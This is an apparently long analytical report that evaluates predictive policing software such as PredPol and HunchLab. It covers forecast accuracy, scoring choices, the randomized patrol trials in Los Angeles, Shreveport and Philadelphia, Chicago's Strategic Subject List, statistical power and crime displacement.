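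This table compares the algorithm's results in the three silent tests with those from Plainfield. The precision figures for Kent and Los Angeles assume that no box contained two crimes in the same shift.

| Test | Area and time flagged | Capture rate | Precision | Lift over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 0.11% | 9.8% | 2.6% | 85 |
| Sevenoaks | 0.12% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 56 |
| Southwest | 1.3% | 4.7% | 1.0% | 3.5 |
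| Plainfield, robbery and assault | 2.1% | 14.4% | 0.6% | 7 to 11 |
| Plainfield, burglary | 3.7% | 6.9% | 0.1% | 2 |

The Plainfield robbery and assault forecasts have the highest capture rate in the table but the second-lowest precision. The Southwest forecasts have lower lift than Plainfield's but higher precision, because Southwest had far more crime.

Precision matters most to the people who live in the boxes where crime is predicted. David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed an early paper by two of PredPol's founders, told The Markup that predicting crime where none occurs is "a destructive issue" because sending police somewhere can have bad consequences.

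### Why a map of past crime is the harder test

Predictions can easily beat chance because crime is so concentrated. The Markup cites research in Seattle in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Random predictions limited to those blocks would have had a lift of about eleven, the same as the Plainfield software's best figure. The comparison is imperfect, because Seattle is a different city and those blocks were identified in hindsight. Even so, a lift of eleven doesn't show that software does more than identify where crime usually happens, which a simple count of past crimes can do at almost no cost.

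The aftershock algorithm's model already includes that count. A square's crime rate λ is its background rate μ plus a temporary rise after each crime, and the program works out from the records how much crime belongs to each part. Starting with trial values, it calculates the probability that each past crime was part of the background, which is μ divided by λ at the time of the crime. It assigns the remaining probability to earlier crimes in the same square.

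If a second burglary occurs in the invented square from the first section ten days after the first burglary, λ is about 0.0174 burglaries a day, of which 0.01 is background. The program counts 58% of the second burglary as background and 42% as an aftershock of the first. It adds up these fractions over all the crimes. It then divides each square's background total by the number of days to get a new μ. To get a new θ, the average number of follow-on crimes, it divides the aftershock total for all squares by the number of crimes. The program repeats the calculation until the values settle.

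If θ settles at zero, every crime counts as background and the forecast becomes a ranking of squares by their crimes over the past 365 days. The silent tests don't show how much the aftershock part adds to that ranking, because Mohler and colleagues scored three-day and seven-day maps but not a year-long one. A year-long map would probably have been much harder to beat. In Southwest, 97% of the algorithm's boxes reappeared the next day and 62% were still there a month later, while only 27% of the analyst's boxes reappeared the next day. The algorithm may have won mainly because it used a whole year of crime data, while the analyst relied on the last week's.

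The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier studies on historical data in which their kind of model beat standard hotspot maps, including one on homicide and gun crime in Chicago. But *Étude critique d'un système d'analyse prédictive* (2014) reports a rerun of that Chicago forecast with a basic ranking of recent hotspots. The basic ranking scored 0.559 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.557 for the original model, a figure read from a digitised graph.

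In *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*, Benbouzid describes asking David Marsan, the French seismologist whose earthquake method PredPol's founders had borrowed, to run it on Chicago crime data. Aftershocks explained only 1.7% of events in Marsan's best model, and he too doubted that such models could predict better than simple hotspot maps. Mohler replied that the share varied greatly between cities and types of crime, from zero to about half, and that Marsan's version had so many parameters that it might be fitting noise. He also accepted that a simpler model might sometimes predict better.

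Complex models had better results in a forecasting contest that the US National Institute of Justice held in Portland, Oregon, in 2017. *Scalable High-Resolution Forecasting of Sparse Spatiotemporal Events with Kernel Methods* (Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues, 2018) describes a winning entry that combined smoothed maps of past crime with several other components and clearly beat a standard smoothed map used alone. Together, these results suggest that a complex model is worth having only in some cities and for some crimes. A police force can find out whether this is true for its own area by comparing the accuracy of any product it is offered with that of a simple map of a year's crime.

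A past-crime map is also a good check on methods that work differently, such as risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from features of the landscape like bars and vacant lots. Wheeler (2020), in *Recent Papers on Hot Spots of Crime in Dallas*, found that assuming future crime would happen where past crime had happened "greatly outperforms" risk terrain modelling on several measures. Risk terrain modelling may still help explain why a place is dangerous, and Newark used it to decide which vacant lots to build on, but its usefulness for these purposes is separate from its accuracy.

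Researchers still often leave this baseline out. *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (2025) compares a new neural network with logistic regression, a random forest and another neural network, but not with a plain count of past crimes. It also gives the most weight to the capture rate, on the grounds that missing a crime means failing to send help where it is needed. This priority is defensible only when the amount of flagged land is fixed.

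### Comparing software with the people who do the job

The analysts used as the benchmark for the algorithm worked in very different ways. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on the forecasts and relied mostly on where prolific offenders lived, worked and met. The Los Angeles analysts spent one and a half to two hours and worked mainly from seven-day crime maps, a habit the researchers call "box-on-the-dots". The Southwest analyst captured 20 crimes, while an unedited seven-day map would have captured 27. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the analyst's judgment improved on the map.

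The test format probably didn't help the analysts, because choosing 40 or 80 small boxes on a map every day is an odd task for a person, though easy for a computer. In the Foothill division, nearly a fifth of the analyst's boxes were in places that had no crime throughout the experiment, and Mohler and colleagues suggest that the limits of working memory may be one reason analysts chose such places. An analyst who normally writes a page about two burglars and the estate they favour may be more useful to police than one would conclude from this score. Still, the algorithm was better than the analysts at choosing boxes in the silent tests, and that is the job it would take over.

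Officers in Elgin told their chief that experience let them make predictions similar to the software's. They may have been right, but nobody wrote their predictions down. Checking would be easy. At the start of each shift, before anyone sees the software's map, a sergeant could mark the same number of boxes as the software and give them to someone who will score both sets of predictions.

### How scoring choices change the result

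The Portland contest shows how much a score can depend on the rules. Teams had to submit their forecasts by 28 February 2017 for periods starting the next day, so nobody could fit a model to the outcomes. But they could choose the size, shape and angle of their grid cells within limits, and could flag anything from 0.25 to 0.75 of the city's roughly 148 square miles.

Mohler and Porter (2017), in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*, openly used the contest's freedom over grid design by having a program search for the cell shape, position and angle that gave the best index on earlier data. For burglary, the index rose from 13.6 with a fixed grid to 18.1 with the adjusted one. The improvement is valid under the contest's rules, but a rival who forecast equally well on an ordinary north-south grid would have scored a quarter lower.

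**The length of the forecast matters too**, because a short forecast may have few events to count. One of Mohler and Porter's models had a burglary index of 29.5 for the first week and 17.6 for the full three months. Portland had 20 burglaries in that first week, and the model captured one. Capturing another would have doubled the index to 59, and capturing none would have made it zero. For car theft, their best index was 24.9 for one week and 52.2 for two. Their street crime forecasts had hundreds or thousands of events to count, and the index stayed between about 85 and 93 at every forecast length.

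The flagged area matters because halving it raises the index as much as doubling the crimes captured. Flaxman and colleagues give the example of a forecast that captures 10% of crime in 0.4% of a city and scores 25. It would score 50 if it captured either 20% of crime in the same area or the same 10% in half the area. A police force would not value those improvements equally, since the first prevents more crime and the second reduces driving.

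The contest also had a prize for the prediction efficiency index, which divides the crimes captured by the most that any forecast could have captured with the same grid and flagged area. For rare crimes, flagging as much land as the rules allow raises this score. Flaxman and colleagues aimed for this index, and they note that the best choice of boxes for one index will often be wrong for the other. Mohler and Porter aimed for the original index and, judging by their scores, flagged the smallest area allowed. Neither team based its choice on how much ground Portland's officers could patrol.

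Shift length can also bias a comparison between methods. *An Event-centric Framework for Predicting Crime Hotspots with Flexible Time Intervals* (2024) reports a score about a third higher than the next-best model's. However, the rival models were trained on six-hour periods and tested on 24-hour ones, a mismatch that the new model was built to handle. The result shows that the new model copes well with a change of period, but not which model is best when each is trained on the period that the police will use. The useful period may also vary through the day. Tompson and Townsley (2010) found in *(Looking) Back to the Future* that taking the time of day into account improved forecasts of street crime for some shifts, depending mostly on how tightly crime clustered in those hours.

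Ferguson, the law professor, told The Markup that Plainfield's windows of more than 11 hours were a flaw in the product, since it was sold as a way to put officers in the right place at the right time. Shorter windows would have made a correct prediction more useful to a patrol but lowered the raw success rate, because fewer crimes occur in two hours than in eleven.

The matching rule changed Plainfield's numbers the most. Fewer than 100 of the unpatrolled predictions, or less than 0.5%, matched a crime of the predicted type. When the reporters accepted a crime of any type, 18% matched. Random boxes would also do better under the looser rule, at about 1.1% by the earlier calculation, so the lift is around 16. PredPol seems to have been good at finding places with a lot of crime but much less good at predicting which type would occur there.

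Box size has a smaller effect. The Markup used wider boxes for scoring, which make random matches more likely too. If all 32 robbery and assault matches lay inside the original 500-foot boxes, the true lift was closer to 16 than to 11. Readers can check this because the predictions, crime reports and code are public in The Markup's *investigation geolitica plainfield*. They could also use those files to compare the software's accuracy with that of a running count of earlier crimes.

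An evaluator should therefore fix the box size, time window and matching rule before the first prediction, and use them for every method being compared. The number of boxes should match the number officers can visit in a shift. The evaluator should also set the length of the test in advance, because someone may be tempted to stop after a good week. Rare crimes need a long test. Plainfield had eight correct burglary predictions in 297 days. At that rate, the city would need about two years of silent testing to have a good chance of telling a real lift of two from luck.

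## Testing whether acting on predictions reduces crime

A silent test cannot show whether acting on a forecast reduces crime. To find out, police and researchers in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia randomly chose the days or districts in which officers would use the forecasts. Chicago's police did not randomise, so evaluators there compared people on the department's list with similar people who were not on it.

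The comparison groups also differed. In Los Angeles and Shreveport, the comparison group had conventional crime maps, so any difference in crime would show what the forecasts added. In Philadelphia, the comparison districts had no map and no extra patrols, so a difference could come from the forecasts, the patrols or both. A police force that already employs a crime analyst needs the kind of comparison made in Los Angeles and Shreveport.

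### Random maps and unplanned patrols in Los Angeles

For several months between November 2011 and January 2013, each of the three Los Angeles divisions chose at random each day between the algorithm's map and an analyst's. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew which was which. Mohler and colleagues excluded days when an analyst was away, which left 510 days, 249 with the algorithm's map and 261 with an analyst's.

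They reported that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. This sounds like a comparison between the two kinds of map, but the figure comes from a regression on patrol time:

crimes that day = μ + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

Here μ is the number of crimes expected in the division if nobody patrols the boxes, and β is the change in crime per minute of patrol. On algorithm days, β was −9.78 crimes per 10,000 minutes. Officers spent about ten hours a day in the boxes, so this amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, out of about 58. The 7.4% reduction is therefore relative to a hypothetical week with no patrols in the boxes, not to a week with the analyst's map.

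The experiment randomized which map officers used, but not how many minutes they spent in the boxes. Officers visited the boxes between calls, and Mohler and colleagues noted that the lengths of the visits were consistent with new calls cutting them short. On a day with many burglaries, officers have more calls to answer and less time for the boxes, so crime would be higher on days with less patrol even if the patrols deterred nobody. Judging by the reported variation in patrol time, it would be enough for each extra crime to keep officers out of the boxes for only about 20 minutes to produce the whole slope.

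Busy days should distort the slope in the same way whichever map officers have, so the difference between the two slopes is more trustworthy than either slope alone. On analyst days, the slope was −4.66 per 10,000 minutes. The standard errors, which measure how much the estimates might vary by chance, were 4.27 for the algorithm and 5.13 for the analysts. The difference between the slopes is 5.12, with a standard error of √(4.27² + 5.13²) = 6.67. The difference is about 0.8 standard errors from zero, and chance would produce one at least this large more than four times in ten. Although only the algorithm slope was statistically significant, the two slopes did not differ significantly from each other.

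The 7.4% fall is also hard to reconcile with the amount of crime in the boxes. In the Southwest division's silent test, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the target crimes, so preventing all of them would have reduced those crimes in the division by less than 5%. A larger fall would require officers to deter crime well outside the boxes. Mohler and colleagues think this can happen, because an offender who sees a patrol may avoid committing crimes for hours.

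A much simpler analysis directly uses the random draw by comparing crime on the days with each map. Mohler and colleagues did not report this comparison, but they published the counts needed for it.

| Division | Crimes per day with algorithm's map | Crimes per day with analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 (62 days) | 5.60 (62 days) |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 (70 days) | 8.93 (82 days) |
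| Southwest | 8.38 (117 days) | 8.43 (117 days) |

Crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days than on analyst days, after adjusting for the different mix of divisions. The 95% interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, is from about 7% lower to 5% higher. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that the algorithm's maps reduced crime more than the analysts' did. A small advantage remains possible, since the interval includes the advantage of about 4% that we would expect if both regression slopes were correct.

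Later researchers have repeated the stronger version of the result. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) wrote in *Predictions put into practice* that the software "reduced crime in comparison to the manual labeling by the crime analysts", but the trial did not establish this.

### Who had a stake in the results

Five of the Los Angeles paper's authors had a stake in PredPol, and two others worked for the police forces in Los Angeles and Kent. The random draw and the identical-looking maps were good safeguards against the authors' interests influencing how officers patrolled, but they could not prevent the authors from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. A published plan that named the main comparison before the trial began would have prevented that.

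Mohler and colleagues also used their regression to project that Los Angeles would save about $17.3 million a year if the whole city used the algorithm. This projection, too, assumes that the boxes would otherwise get no patrols. They used the same method to project savings of $8.2 million a year from patrols using analysts' maps. Even if both regression slopes are right, Los Angeles would save only the difference, about $9.1 million a year, by replacing its analysts' maps with the software.

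The other trials had fewer commercial ties. Shreveport's police built their own model, and outside researchers evaluated it. The Philadelphia researchers declared no financial interest in the software company, though one of them, Kevin Bethel, was the deputy police commissioner in charge of patrol. A senior police officer may want a programme to succeed as much as a vendor does. Bethel's involvement probably also made the trial possible, because researchers cannot assign patrol cars to districts without someone in his position.

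### A programme that faded in Shreveport

The Shreveport police ran their trial from June to December 2012. The research institute RAND evaluated it and published the results in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014). On the department's monthly maps, analysts coloured a 400-foot square orange if it had a 40% to 60% chance of at least one property crime and red if the chance was higher.

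Three districts got these maps and paid officers overtime to patrol the marked squares. Three comparison districts also used overtime patrols against property crime, but sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered. The police randomised four high-crime districts separately from two with less crime, so that neither group would get most of the high-crime ones.

Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district where officers had predictive maps and by about 24 in the comparison districts. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54, so it could easily be due to chance. RAND offered three possible explanations for the lack of a detectable effect.

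The trial may have had too little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, but RAND calculated 10% to 30% for its tests. The trial covered only six districts for seven months, and crime counts varied widely, so crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the drop.

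**The police may not have carried out the programme as planned.** Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what officers would do in the marked squares, but the meetings never took place, and each of the two police commands chose its own approach. Command 1, which covered two of the predictive districts, sent out pairs of officers who did not have to answer routine calls. They stopped people for minor violations, looked for those with serious records, and questioned neighbours after a burglary. Command 2, which covered the third district, concentrated on drugs and truancy, and its officers patrolled alone and also answered calls.

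Officers' monthly hours also dropped sharply, from between 1,140 and 1,320 in June to August to 410 in September and 351 in December. Holidays, illness and injuries left Command 1 short of staff, while Command 2 lacked suitable vehicles and competed with more attractive overtime jobs. Nobody told RAND that the hours were cut because crime was under control.

**The idea behind the programme may have been wrong.** The model may have added little to what officers could learn from an ordinary crime map. The marked squares changed little from month to month, and RAND's researchers saw officers look at a new map and say they already knew where the hot spots were. The commander of the third district complained that a month-long forecast was too vague to direct a patrol.

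These explanations lead to different decisions. A police force should repeat an underpowered trial on a larger scale, fix a badly run programme before testing it again, and end a programme if the idea behind it is wrong. Shreveport's results cannot show which explanation is right, because all three problems may have been present at once.

In its exploratory analysis, RAND found that property crime in Command 1 fell by 35% relative to its comparison districts during the first four months, a statistically significant result. Officers worked the most hours during this period, so the programme may have worked while the police were running it properly.

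There are several reasons to doubt this result. RAND chose the four-month period after studying the data, and ran 18 tests. Much of the result came from September, when officers' hours had already dropped. In November and December, crime in the two Command 1 districts rose relative to the comparison districts. Crime in the predictive and comparison districts had also diverged by similar amounts several times in the previous five years. RAND warned that the early decline in crime might be natural variation and recommended further testing of Command 1's methods.

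RAND also estimated that the districts with predictive maps spent 6% to 10% less on these operations than the comparison districts. The difference is a real saving only if both groups would otherwise have needed the same amount of overtime. The programme lost most of its staff hours partway through, which would have reduced spending whether or not the maps helped.

### Marked cars in Philadelphia

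In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) asked what police should do with a forecast. They randomly assigned 20 of the city's police districts to four groups of five, after sorting them by crime, income and ethnic composition to make the groups similar.

- In "awareness" districts, officers heard at roll call which areas the software had chosen and were asked to pay attention to them when they could.
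- In marked-car districts, officers also got this briefing, and a uniformed crew patrolled the areas in a marked police car.
- Unmarked-car districts had the same arrangement, but with an unmarked car and often plain clothes.
- Control districts had no access to the software and carried on as usual.

The property crime phase covered the 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. shift from June to August 2015. The researchers then randomised the districts again for a violent crime phase, which covered 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. from November to January.

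The software, HunchLab, selected three 500-foot squares per district for each shift, however much crime the district had. It also varied its choices slightly at random, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same places was boring. The fixed number and the random variation both made the forecasts less accurate. Because crews had to drive through the surrounding streets, Ratcliffe and colleagues counted crime in the three squares and in the squares next to them.

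During the property crime phase, marked-car areas had 31% fewer property crimes than expected from the control areas. The other two groups had an estimated 11% and 13% more than the controls. All three estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for marked cars runs from a 73% fall to a 78% rise.

Ratcliffe and colleagues report a two-tailed p-value of 0.21 for the marked-car result, but it appears to be one-tailed. On the scale of their statistical model, the estimate is 0.78 standard deviations from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.22 for one tail and 0.44 for two. If marked cars made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would be common.

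The patrols were also less intensive than planned. Researchers rode along on 79 property crime shifts and recorded the crew's main activity every 15 minutes. At least half of the crews were in the target areas for only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift. Some officers had made arrests and could not be replaced, and some cars had broken down. The researchers counted these shifts anyway, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. This measures the programme's likely effect in practice, including its failures, and prevents researchers from keeping only the shifts that went well.

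Officers suspected that local people had learned to recognise the unmarked cars, partly because the same vehicles kept circling the same few streets. The results for the unmarked-car group may therefore reflect a mixture of hidden surveillance and visible patrol.

### How many crimes a trial needs

The control areas had only 68 property crimes in the whole phase, and a short calculation shows why that is too few. Suppose that control areas have N crimes and patrols cut crime by 20%, so that similar treated areas have 0.8N. The expected difference is 0.2N. If crimes occur independently, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the total count, √(1.8N). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the expected difference must be about 2.8 standard errors:

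0.2N = 2.8 × √(1.8N)

N = 2.8² × 1.8 / 0.2² ≈ 350

With 68 crimes instead of 350, the chance of detecting a 20% cut was about 23%. Property crime would have had to fall by about 43% for an 80% chance of detection. In the violent crime phase, the control areas had 24 crimes, and violent crime would have had to fall by about two-thirds for the same chance. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the districts were otherwise alike, but the five control areas in the property phase had between 8 and 22 crimes each.

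Police like precise forecasts because officers can concentrate on a few small places, but so few crimes happen in those places that evaluators struggle to measure the effect of patrols. Counting crime over a larger area gives bigger numbers but dilutes the effect. Suppose the forecast boxes contain 5% of a division's crime and patrols prevent a fifth of it. Crime in the division then falls by only 1%. To detect that reliably, a trial would need about 156,000 crimes in its comparison group, and the Los Angeles trial had about 2,000.

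Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), two members of the Philadelphia team, examined whether a different design would have helped. *Was the pope to blame?* refers to Pope Francis's visit in September 2015, which kept the police too busy to extend the property crime phase. They calculated the statistical power of several hypothetical versions of the trial, using both a standard formula and simulation.

| Version of the trial | Power, standard formula | Power, simulation |
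|---|---|---|
| As it was run | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as long | 14% | 24% |
| 15 marked-car districts instead of 5 | 24% | 36% |
| 23 marked-car and 23 control districts | 32% | 63% |
| Patrol areas 5 times larger | 36% | over 99% |
| Patrol areas 15 times larger | 85% | over 99% |

Doubling the length of the experiment would hardly have helped because the researchers had randomised districts, not days. More days would give a better estimate of crime in each district, but with only five districts in each group, the groups might still differ for reasons unrelated to the patrols. Enlarging the patrol areas was the only single change that raised statistical power above 80%.

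Every version in the table assumes that marked cars reduce the share of days with a property crime in the three squares by 60%. That figure comes from the trial, where the share was 3.3% in control districts and 1.3% in marked-car districts. Each group had five districts for 90 days, so these shares amount to about 15 days with a crime in the control group and 6 in the marked-car group. If the true effect was smaller, as seems likely, the trial had even less power than Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated.

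They also assumed that crime would rise in proportion to the area patrolled and that one car would remain just as effective. Both assumptions are optimistic, because the software had already picked the squares with the most expected crime and the car would have more ground to cover. The simulation does allow for some loss of effectiveness, since a 35% reduction in areas five times larger would still have had an 84% chance of being detected. Larger areas would also put more residents under police attention, which Taylor and Ratcliffe list as a downside that a trial should measure.

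A trial in Pittsburgh suggests that predictive patrols could become much less effective if expanded. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports that a small programme of patrols in predicted hot spots produced small but statistically significant falls in crime. It argues that adding more hot spots would have spread the officers too thinly and might have made the forecasts of temporary hot spots less accurate. Foot patrols significantly reduced violent crime, but car patrols did not.

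The Pittsburgh researchers used a crossover design, in which areas take turns receiving the extra patrols. Comparing each area with itself removes much of the variation between districts that affected the other trials. The design also avoids over-policing or neglecting one neighbourhood for the whole experiment. It fails if the effect of patrols continues into the periods without them. The researchers thought this unlikely over the length of their trial, but possible if the treatment went on for longer.

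### Two verdicts on the same trial

Ratcliffe and colleagues describe their marked-car result as "modest" evidence and repeatedly warn that the crime counts were low. But they include it among the first "positive robust empirical findings" from a randomised test of a predictive policing tactic. They argue that readers should not judge it by statistical significance alone, because their data covered all recorded crime in the study areas and they saw no reason to treat it as a sample from a larger population.

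That argument does not remove the relevant uncertainty, because even a complete count of crime in five districts cannot show how much crime those districts would have had without the marked cars. The evidence slightly favours marked cars, but "robust" is too strong a word for a result that is also compatible with a large increase in crime.

CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's website for rating crime programmes, reached the opposite conclusion. It rates the Philadelphia programme "Ineffective", which it defines as unlikely to achieve its aims, partly because violent crime rose by 56% in awareness districts and 24% in marked-car districts. It calls both increases statistically significant. Ratcliffe and colleagues report the same percentages but say that neither was significant. The increases also started from a very low base, since the control areas had only 24 violent crimes.

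The site also reports that marked cars led to a significant 46% fall in property crime. In the original paper, 46% is an estimate for the eight hours after the patrol shift, and the reported effect was not significant either. The trial was too small to show whether the patrols worked, but a police chief who relied on the site's rating would believe that researchers had tested the programme well and found that it failed.

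Taylor and Ratcliffe later suggested that the marked cars had probably reduced property crime across whole districts, although the original paper described this as unlikely. Their evidence is a smoothed graph in which weekly crime in the marked-car districts fell below its expected range during the trial. The graph is weak support for a district-wide effect. The dip began before the patrols did, which Taylor and Ratcliffe attribute to smoothing across neighbouring weeks, and they call the analysis exploratory.

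### A list without instructions in Chicago

The person-based programme in Chicago is harder to evaluate. In the 2013 pilot of its Strategic Subject List, the police department used a statistical model of who had been arrested with whom to name the 426 people it considered at highest risk of gun violence. Headquarters sent the names to district commanders and let them decide what to do. A commander might offer help, threaten prosecution, or simply tell officers to watch the people listed, so Saunders and colleagues had to evaluate a mix of responses rather than one programme.

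Saunders and colleagues used propensity score matching to compare people on the list with people who were not on it but who, based on their recorded characteristics, had a similar estimated chance of being put on it. People on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. The researchers also examined the citywide trend in homicides and found no sign that the pilot had reduced them.

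However, people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. If so, they were using a programme meant to prevent violence as an investigative tool, with no evidence that the people listed were any safer. The arrests also cannot confirm that the predictions were accurate, because the list may have influenced whom officers arrested.

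Matching is weaker than randomisation because it adjusts only for characteristics in the records. The police had chosen the people they considered most at risk, so the comparison group may have been at somewhat lower risk even after matching. In that case, the list could have prevented some shootings and still appeared to have no effect. The listed people's higher risk could also explain some of their extra arrests.

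The number of deaths was probably too small to reveal a modest benefit. Saunders and colleagues note that even a person at "very high risk" of homicide might have a 1% chance of being killed in a year. At that rate, about four of the 426 people would be killed each year. Even halving those deaths would be almost impossible to distinguish from chance, or to see in the homicide total of a city the size of Chicago. Non-fatal shootings are more common, so measuring them would give an evaluation more statistical power.

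CEBCP's *Individuals*, an entry in a catalogue of policing research, classes the Chicago study as rigorous and summarises its result as "No evidence of effect". That summary is accurate for victimisation, but it omits the increase in arrests, the only change the study found for people on the list.

### What the reviews conclude

In 2018, the National Academies found too few rigorous studies to draw firm conclusions about either crime prediction software or the police tactics used with it. The most systematic review since then, *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (Lee, Bradford and Posch, 2024), identified 161 studies of place-based tools and classed only six as strong evidence. It concluded that policymakers still needed more research before relying on claims of effectiveness.

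Lee and colleagues sorted the studies into four types. The strongest studies tested a tool in the field and checked whether crime had moved elsewhere, and the next strongest tested a tool in the field without that check. The third type measured accuracy on past data, and the weakest only identified factors that might help predict crime. These types usefully separate accuracy from effects on crime, but they don't account for a trial's size. A field trial with 24 crimes in its control areas could count as strong evidence, even though it could detect only a very large effect.

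The review also cites the Los Angeles trial among the studies with favourable results. The direct comparison in that trial shows almost no difference between the two kinds of map, so counting studies for and against would be misleading. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, an overview from the think tank R Street, describes the results as mixed and says that police need to confirm that their tools work. One participant at a National Academies workshop called for randomised trials of place-based models.

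The evidence is much better that patrols can reduce crime when police concentrate them in small areas. CrimeSolutions rates hot spots policing as effective against crime overall. A meta-analysis, *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?* (2024), concludes that patrols bring greater benefits the more closely police target them at particular places and times. It is still unclear how much a complex forecast adds to an ordinary crime map.

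An earlier experiment in Philadelphia, which Mohler and colleagues describe, shows that police can reduce crime without such a forecast. Researchers ranked hot spots by a simple weighted count of crimes over the previous three years, with the most recent year counting most. Officers then patrolled 60 of them on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and crime was 23% lower than in 60 similar hot spots. Few police forces could keep up that level of patrol.

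David Weisburd told a National Academies workshop in 2024 that "a new era of predictive policing" might be about to begin. The trials cannot show whether newer software works better, so a vendor who claims that it does still has to demonstrate it in a field trial.

### "No effect found" and "no effect"

RAND's report on PILOT, the Shreveport programme, at one point treats a lack of evidence for an effect as evidence of no effect. It states that the difference was not statistically significant, "meaning that PILOT did not reduce property crime". The next sentence correctly says that there was no statistical evidence of a reduction. A trial with a 10% to 30% chance of detecting a real effect will usually find no significant difference, whether or not the programme works.

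The 95% intervals show more clearly what each trial can rule out. The Los Angeles and Shreveport intervals below are calculated from the published figures.

| Trial | Comparison | Estimated change in crime | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Algorithm's maps with analysts' maps | −1% | −7% to +5% |
| Shreveport | Predictive maps with ordinary maps | −5% | −36% to +27% |
| Philadelphia, property crime | Marked cars with usual policing | −31% | −73% to +78% |

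The Shreveport interval should be even wider, because the usual formula understates the uncertainty with only six districts. The Philadelphia interval ranges from preventing most property crime to greatly increasing it. Both intervals are far too wide to show that acting on predictions has no effect.

The Los Angeles trial provides the most precise comparison. Switching from the analysts' maps to the algorithm's is unlikely to have reduced total crime by more than about 7%, at the level of patrol those divisions had. Before concluding that the switch was not worth making, a police force would have to decide how large a reduction would justify the cost. The trial would be good evidence against buying the software if the force needed a 10% reduction, but it would need a larger trial if 3% were enough.

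## Checking whether crime moved elsewhere

Criminologists call it displacement when crime moves to another place, time, method or target in response to police action. A burglar who notices patrols might break in a few streets away, come back after the shift ends, use the back garden instead of the front door, or steal from parked cars instead of houses. An evaluator who counts crime only where the police patrolled will see the same fall whether the burglar gave up or went to another street.

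Patrols can also reduce crime beyond the places or times that the police targeted. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, a review of earlier studies, credits Ron Clarke and David Weisburd with naming this effect "diffusion of benefits" in 1994. Diffusion can happen because offenders don't know exactly where the patrols end, or because the motive for a crime was temporary, such as a quarrel outside a bar.

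### How nearby crime changes the result

In this invented example, crime always falls by 20 in the blocks that police patrol. The overall result depends on the blocks around them.

| Patrolled blocks | Nearby blocks | Net change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −8 | −28 | Larger gain, through diffusion |
| −20 | +8 | −12 | Smaller gain, after partial displacement |
| −20 | +20 | 0 | No gain |
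| −20 | +26 | +6 | Net loss |

Patrols that move crime elsewhere can cause a net loss. A thief who leaves a rich street for a poor one may steal more often to make the same money, and the police may have taken officers from the nearby blocks to staff the patrols.

Displacement also distorts a trial when crime moves into the control areas. Suppose that treated and control areas would each have had 100 crimes without the patrols. Patrols stop 20 crimes in the treated areas, but 10 of them happen in the control areas instead. The evaluator compares 80 crimes with 110 and reports a fall of 27%, although total crime fell by only 5%, from 200 to 190. If all 20 crimes had moved, the evaluator would report a fall of a third, although total crime had not fallen at all. Diffusion of the patrols' benefits into the control areas makes the patrols look less effective than they were.

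### Where and when to look

The usual check is to draw a buffer zone around each treated area and each control area, and compare crime in the two sets of buffers. The buffer width is a compromise, because a wider buffer includes crimes by offenders who travel further but also more unrelated crime, which makes displacement harder to detect. If 20 crimes move into a narrow buffer that would otherwise have had 50, the evaluator compares 70 crimes with about 50. The standard error of that difference is about 11, so the evaluator would miss even total displacement more often than not. In a wider buffer that would otherwise have had 400 crimes, the standard error is about 29, and the same 20 crimes would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

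In the Philadelphia trial, Ratcliffe and colleagues counted the squares next to the forecast squares as part of the treated area and used no separate buffer. Their total therefore included crime that moved one square over, but not crime that moved further. They also point out that taking a car and its crew from other duties may have slowed the response to calls elsewhere in the district. That could raise crime there even if no offender moved.

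In Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues measured crime across whole police divisions, so moving a burglary from a patrolled box to another street in the same division did not count as a success. This design still misses crime that moves into a neighbouring division. Delayed crime can also distort the result, because the type of map was chosen at random each day, and the researchers accept that nothing guaranteed the days were independent. Suppose patrols on a day with the algorithm's map delay two burglaries until the next day, which is about equally likely to have either map. On average, one burglary lands on an algorithm day and one on an analyst day. Algorithm days then have one burglary fewer than normal and analyst days one more, so the trial would show a difference of two even though the patrols prevented nothing. The measured difference between the maps was only about 1%, so there was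 little apparent benefit for displacement to explain.

The Philadelphia researchers checked whether crime had moved to later hours by counting crime in the eight hours after each patrol shift. In the marked-car districts, the share of these eight-hour periods with a property crime was about 40% lower than expected from the control districts (p = 0.07). Ratcliffe and colleagues call this a diffusion of benefits but note that it was not statistically significant. If this p-value is one-tailed, as the one for their main result appears to be, the two-tailed value is about 0.14.

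Delayed reporting is also a simpler explanation for some of the fall. The researchers had to time property crimes by when victims reported them, so a noon burglary discovered at six in the evening counted towards the later period. Fewer burglaries during the patrols would therefore reduce the evening figures even if the patrols had no lasting effect. The check also stopped at midnight, eight hours before the next patrol.

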